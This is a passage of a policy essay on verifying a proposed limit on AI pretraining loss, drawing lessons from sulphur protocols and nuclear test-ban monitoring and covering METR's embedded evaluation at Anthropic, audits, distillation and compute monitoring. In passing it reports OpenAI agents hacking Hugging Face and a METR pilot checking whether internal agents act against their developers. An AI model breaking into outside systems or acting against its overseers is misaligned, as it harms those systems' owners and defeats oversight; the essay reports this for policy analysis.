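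Better measurement improved the next sulphur agreement. The 30 percent cut was a round number, applied regardless of where the sulphur landed. For the 1994 protocol, negotiators used "critical loads", estimates of how much acid the soil and water in each place could absorb without harm. They also used a computer model to search for the cheapest way to reduce the excess. Each country received its own ceiling. Nobody has an equivalent of a critical load for AI, so a limit on log-perplexity would resemble the 30 percent cut in that people could agree on the number before they could fully justify it.

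### The bomb that looked like an earthquake

Negotiators on nuclear testing tried to agree on the science first. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to determine whether instruments could detect secret tests. They concluded that about 170 stations on land and 10 on ships could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit sites where the readings could indicate either an explosion or an earthquake. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests and negotiate a treaty.

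The experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion. After the United States set off several more that October, American scientists reported that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The same network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators suspected a trick and at first refused to discuss the new data.

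Then the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 if it set off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. A 300-kiloton bomb might then look like a one-kiloton bomb. When American scientists tried this with a very small bomb in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, they got a factor of about 70. Some of the people who raised these problems wanted a treaty that worked and others wanted no treaty at all, but both groups asked for better detection. An AI company that opposed a limit could likewise keep finding real faults in the way others measured loss.

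To get around the disagreement, Eisenhower proposed in February 1960 that the treaty ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which instruments could identify more reliably. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in March, on condition that both sides also voluntarily stopped smaller tests. In May it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit that might have settled the remaining differences collapsed.

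By early 1963 the dispute over inspections had narrowed to how many to allow each year, with the Soviet Union offering three and the United States wanting seven. Negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty that summer, and weapons designers then moved their work underground, where about three quarters of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Kaplan of Anthropic expects that if AI companies limit pretraining loss, developers will similarly shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

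### The moratorium

While these talks went on, the three countries that then had nuclear weapons stopped testing. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. Each government announced its own halt without signing an agreement, and there were no inspections or penalties. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first.

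| Year | American tests | Soviet tests | British and French tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 |

France, which had made no such promise, carried out the three tests in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after saying it would. It tested so many bombs that autumn that it must have been preparing for months while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union. In 1962 the nuclear powers tested more bombs than in any other year.

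The moratorium kept the three countries from testing weapons for 34 months, which is longer than any pause AI companies have proposed. It also gave negotiators time, although they didn't finish a treaty in it. Poor detection didn't cause it to fail. The Soviet Union announced what it was doing, and Western instruments recorded the explosions. But they couldn't show the preparations beforehand, and breaking the moratorium carried no agreed penalty. (The crisis over Berlin that summer had also made restraint less attractive.)

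### Seismologists rehearse a treaty

The arguments of 1958 and 1959 greatly advanced seismology. The United States paid for about 120 standard stations around the world in the 1960s, and their records helped geologists establish that the continents move. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva acted on a Swedish proposal and set up a group of scientific experts from East and West to design a system for exchanging seismic data. Its members were not supposed to decide whether a particular tremor was a bomb, which made it easier for rival governments to let them work together.

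The group tested its designs. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries exchanged basic readings, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, and in 1995 they began a continuous trial with a data centre near Washington. Negotiations on a complete test ban had opened in January 1994, and diplomats could take over much of a monitoring system that scientists had already tested. The United Nations adopted the treaty in September 1996.

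That is good evidence that technical preparation can shorten negotiations, though the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. The group had existed for 18 years before governments were ready to use its work. The treaty still isn't in force, because all 44 named countries have to ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, some opponents argued that monitors could miss small tests, much as others had argued 40 years earlier.

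The monitoring network operates anyway. It recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton, but detection did not stop North Korea from testing. By contrast, none of the older nuclear powers announced a nuclear explosion from 1999 through 2025, although no treaty in force banned underground tests.

So a voluntary halt can last for decades. But by the 1990s the five older powers had tested about 2,000 bombs and had comparatively little to learn from another test. In 1958 they were still designing new kinds of weapons and could learn a lot from each test. AI developers' position is closer to that of the nuclear powers in 1958, because they expect their next models to be much more capable.

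### Measuring from outside

Sulphur and seismic waves cross borders, so a Norwegian chemist could find foreign sulphur in Norwegian rain and a Swedish seismologist could record a Soviet bomb, whether or not the governments responsible wanted them to. But outsiders can't calculate a base model's loss if the company keeps the model to itself, and they may not even know that the model exists.

European governments reported their own sulphur emissions, so the air pollution agreements also depended on trust. Di Primio found that some countries' figures had gaps or repeated the same round number for years, and that nobody had ever used EMEP's data to verify compliance. But EMEP's data still provided a rough check. *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)* reports that sulphur in Europe's air and rain fell by 70 to 90 percent after 1980, in line with the cuts that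 governments had reported. If governments had not made those cuts, the rain would have stayed acid. An AI company that reported too high a loss for an unreleased model would leave no comparable evidence outside its own computers.

The people who measured acid rain also had different interests from the people who measure loss. Norway and Sweden paid for much of the early research because acid rain was harming them, so they had a strong reason to look for emissions that others had missed. The people who measure loss work for the companies whose progress a limit would restrain.

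Computation is easier to observe from outside, but seismologists found that outside measurements can mislead people who don't know enough about the source. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Much of the disagreement arose because the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produced a larger signal.

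Seismologists convert magnitude (m) to explosive power in kilotons (Y) with a different formula for each site:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan therefore had a magnitude of about 6.08. Someone who used the Nevada formula would have estimated it at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference but disagreed about how much.

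Outside estimates of AI progress would have a similar problem. An observer who knew only how much computing power two companies used would misjudge their models if one company had better training methods.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with their problem by giving each other's scientists access to their test sites. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion in Kazakhstan with a cable buried close to the bomb, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after it was signed. Seismologists could collect useful data throughout those years without visiting the test sites, but anyone who wants to measure a closed model's loss independently needs access from the start.

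## Checking the numbers and covering those who stay out

Anyone who can run a closed model can calculate its loss fairly easily. To trust a company's published figure, a checker also has to establish that the figure is recent and belongs to the model the company named, that the model did not train on the test text, and that the company isn't holding back a better model. Even a perfect check would miss companies that publish nothing, and several of the developers closest behind the leaders are in China.

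### What a checker has to establish

A company could report an older model's loss under a newer model's name. To prevent this, a checker can take a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. The company deposits the hash when it reports the loss. An auditor who later tests a file with the same hash knows it is the same model.

Later training changes the numbers in the file, so the hash of a finished product never matches the hash of its base model. To connect the two, an auditor needs the versions the company saved along the way. The auditor can then repeat short stretches of training to check whether one version leads to the next. If 5 percent of the recorded stretches are false, an auditor who repeats 60 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false one. If only 1 percent are, the chance drops to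 45 percent.

A third party can prevent most leaks by keeping the test text secret and recent, and statistical tests can catch some of the rest. Yonatan Oren and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model trained on a set of test questions often assigns a higher probability to their original order than to a shuffled one. If the original order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 100. Leaks lower a model's measured loss, so they matter mainly while companies use low losses to advertise their models.

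It is much harder to show that a company has no better model. An auditor could try to account for all the company's computing. Suppose it has 200,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days they can do about 6 × 10^26 operations. If the company's records account for 90 percent of that, about 6 × 10^25 operations are missing, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. Records complete enough to satisfy most financial auditors could therefore fail to reveal the training of a powerful model.

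| What to establish | Secret test run by a third party | Periodic audit | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure belongs to the named model | Yes, for the file tested | Yes, from hashes and training records | Yes |
| The model did not train on the test text | Mostly, if the text is new | Partly, by searching the training data | Partly, in the same way |
| The company has no better model | No | Only up to the audit date, with complete computing records | Probably, if staff talk to them |
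| The figure is recent | Only if tests are frequent | Not between audits | Yes |

Embedded evaluators do best on the two hardest points because they can notice things nobody has reported, such as a team suddenly using a model the evaluators haven't heard of.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR carried out the main trial of this kind so far. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The investigators wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow that progress down.

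According to METR's list, which thezvi quotes, the reviewers saw extensive material, including test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, the computing power used for training, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. They also held about 15 interviews, but these excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

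METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR says this may be because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

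The unreleased models made an important difference. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the latest internal models, was about 1.7. thezvi thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Figures for products alone would have missed three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

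METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this estimate very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without its help Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

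Anthropic staff who used the best internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is compatible with a doubling in the company's pace if AI speeds up only part of the work. If 55 percent of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole job takes half as long. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Those programmers used much weaker models, so the size of the error may be different now.

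The investigators found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, though their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, they also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic is therefore some way from full recursive self-improvement, but METR thinks faster acceleration is a significant risk.

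### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and METR could say whether Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR then disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including analysis of several bottlenecks.

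McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a good one, since a report meant to support pacing would defeat its purpose if competitors learned from it how to speed up. But readers, including rival companies deciding whether to slow down, have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

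A government could see the full version without publishing it. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it. Giving an agency a confidential copy would protect Anthropic's methods from competitors and let someone besides METR look for mistakes.

Someone needs the chance to check companies' numbers, because METR has found mistakes in Anthropic's own reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found in November that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

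METR also thought that Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But the review came out 113 days after the date it covered. At 1.9 times the old pace, that is enough time for as much progress as used to take about seven months. If a company must stop at a threshold, someone has to settle doubtful cases within days, and METR has no power to settle them.

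### Have the companies opened their doors?

McCandlish says METR's study began well before Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators and is separate from it. Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

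The new publishing terms are much better than those for the earlier study. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* explains that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and that Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information. METR may also object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. If Anthropic keeps to these terms, it should not be able to cut most of the key evidence from the embedded team's reports.

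NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. METR could measure a model's loss without knowing its architecture, but it would have more trouble estimating training computation, because the usual method depends on the number of parameters.

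Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is setting up three levels of access, and so far only METR is at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without permission but see less than METR. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July.

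Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it examines. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A company may not renew access for an evaluator that embarrasses it. Governments could fix this by assigning evaluators to companies.

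OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to Anthropic's. It has worked with METR before, most recently on tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, but testing one model before launch is very different from working on site while the company trains the next. Thezvi judged that, by December, neither company had fully provided the employee-like access it had promised.

METR has already checked several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR wanted to assess whether agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. The same access would have let one team run the same prediction test on all four companies' best models in the same month. So the companies have already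 agreed to access close to what a comparable loss figure requires, though only for a pilot.

### What the White House accord adds

The White House accord, signed on 29 September, commits companies to four layers of control. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and whether they break into outside systems. An internal team checks this monitoring, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives reports from both. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also quotes a line saying that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

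Companies must set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. They will therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. This is manageable if the auditors help write the standards, but worse if companies choose auditors who expect weak standards.

The auditors will also check less than pacing would require. They will assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass even if its capability figure was six months old or had never been published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors who used six different tests. The companies do plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could use those meetings to adopt a common loss test.

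The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which pretrained its own very large model this year, has not signed, and neither have the newer American laboratories founded by former OpenAI staff.

The US government may have comparable measurements that it won't share. An executive order of 2 June provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In September, policy groups used a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask President Trump to release a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which was still confidential. Secret tests are harder to train for, so some should probably stay secret. But Chinese officials will not accept a limit based on an American test they can't see.

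### The companies behind the leaders

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk more recently estimated almost the same gap, and attributed about half of Chinese developers' closeness to their ability to follow American work.

One way to follow a leading developer is distillation, which means sending its model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This can cost much less than discovering how to produce those answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

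In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. How much it matters is disputed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. (It is common in the United States too, and not illegal in itself.)

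The effect of an American pause depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying the leaders. Suppose a follower is 6.5 months behind and would progress at a fraction r of the leaders' normal speed if it had nothing new to copy. After a pause of t months, the gap is 6.5 − rt months, so the follower catches up after 6.5/r months. The leaders could therefore pause for 6.5 months before losing their lead if r is 1, or 13 months if r is 0.5. A developer that could only copy would never overtake them, and would stop advancing soon after the leaders paused.

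Whether the gap shrinks or grows also depends on the kind of pause. A limit on pretraining loss produces a pause in which American companies stop training but keep selling their best models, so followers still have something to copy and the gap shrinks. The gap grows if the companies instead keep training but withhold their new models, because followers then lose their source. Companies worried only about China would choose this second kind of pause, which would do nothing for safety inside their own laboratories.

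Distillation also weakens such a limit directly. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can be considerably more capable than its own pretraining would suggest, much as OpenAI's o3 was. A follower could comply by staying above the agreed loss and still gain some of the abilities the limit was meant to delay.

Outsiders can check open-weight models more easily than any others, though these models are also the hardest to control. Several leading Chinese developers publish their base models' weights, so outsiders could plot many Chinese models on the same chart as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and estimate r from how fast the Chinese models improve when American releases slow down. That would give American companies better evidence of how long they could safely pause. But the estimate would be too low if the developers were holding back better models, and some do keep their largest models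 closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. If one turns out to have passed a limit, thousands of people may already have copies, and some will have removed its safeguards. Any rule for open-weight developers therefore has to apply before release, when their models are as hidden from outsiders as any other developer's.

New entrants become a bigger problem the longer a limit lasts. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of prediction error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. Training it in 90 days would require about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips now, 4,000 after two years and 500 after four. The group able to train it would grow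 from a few governments and large companies to include many universities.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders met twice in the autumn of 2026. After a state visit to Washington in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praises the channel in his November essay and links to the White House fact sheet on the visit. The fact sheet is an American summary of what the two sides agreed, and it contains no limit on either country's AI development.

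President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

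This is less than the two countries managed two years earlier on a narrower question. In their written accounts of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, both governments said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was giving up anything it wanted, which probably made agreement easier, but a limit on training would require both to give something up.

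An incident channel could still help with shared measurement. If officials on each side get used to telling the other side promptly when a model has escaped or attacked something, they will have people and procedures in place for exchanging other information. They could begin with figures for models that are already public, since that would reveal nothing secret.

### Watching the computers

A government can learn about a company that publishes nothing by looking at its computers. The 32,000 chips in the example above would need about 45 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, which is as much as tens of thousands of homes use. A building that uses that much is difficult to hide. Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the capacity of large AI data centres, which it makes from satellite images and building permits, partly by counting cooling equipment.

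But an ordinary data centre can use 45 megawatts too, and a picture of the roof doesn't show whether the machines inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways states could find out. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and his colleagues expect that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

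| Method | What it can show | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Yes |
| Records of chip sales | Who bought chips, except through smugglers | Yes, with gaps |
| Inspections and interviews on site | What staff say they are doing, and what the records show | Yes, if the host government agrees |
| Location checks on chips | That a chip is not in a forbidden country | Early versions exist |
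| Devices that confirm what chips are computing | Whether a training run keeps to the rules | No |

A location check relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer does not show where the chip is, because anyone can add a delay. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could run this check for customers who chose to install it.

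Such a check does not show what the chip is doing, and China has reason to distrust any device that America designs. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that there were any. China also makes its own AI chips, which American software would not cover. Monitoring devices for a treaty would probably have to come from a joint project whose designs both governments could inspect, and that project has not begun.

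Governments don't need a treaty to monitor computers on their own territory. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models on their machines. A rule like that could cover a Chinese developer renting chips in Virginia, or a new company that hadn't been invited to join a voluntary arrangement, but not a data centre in Inner Mongolia.
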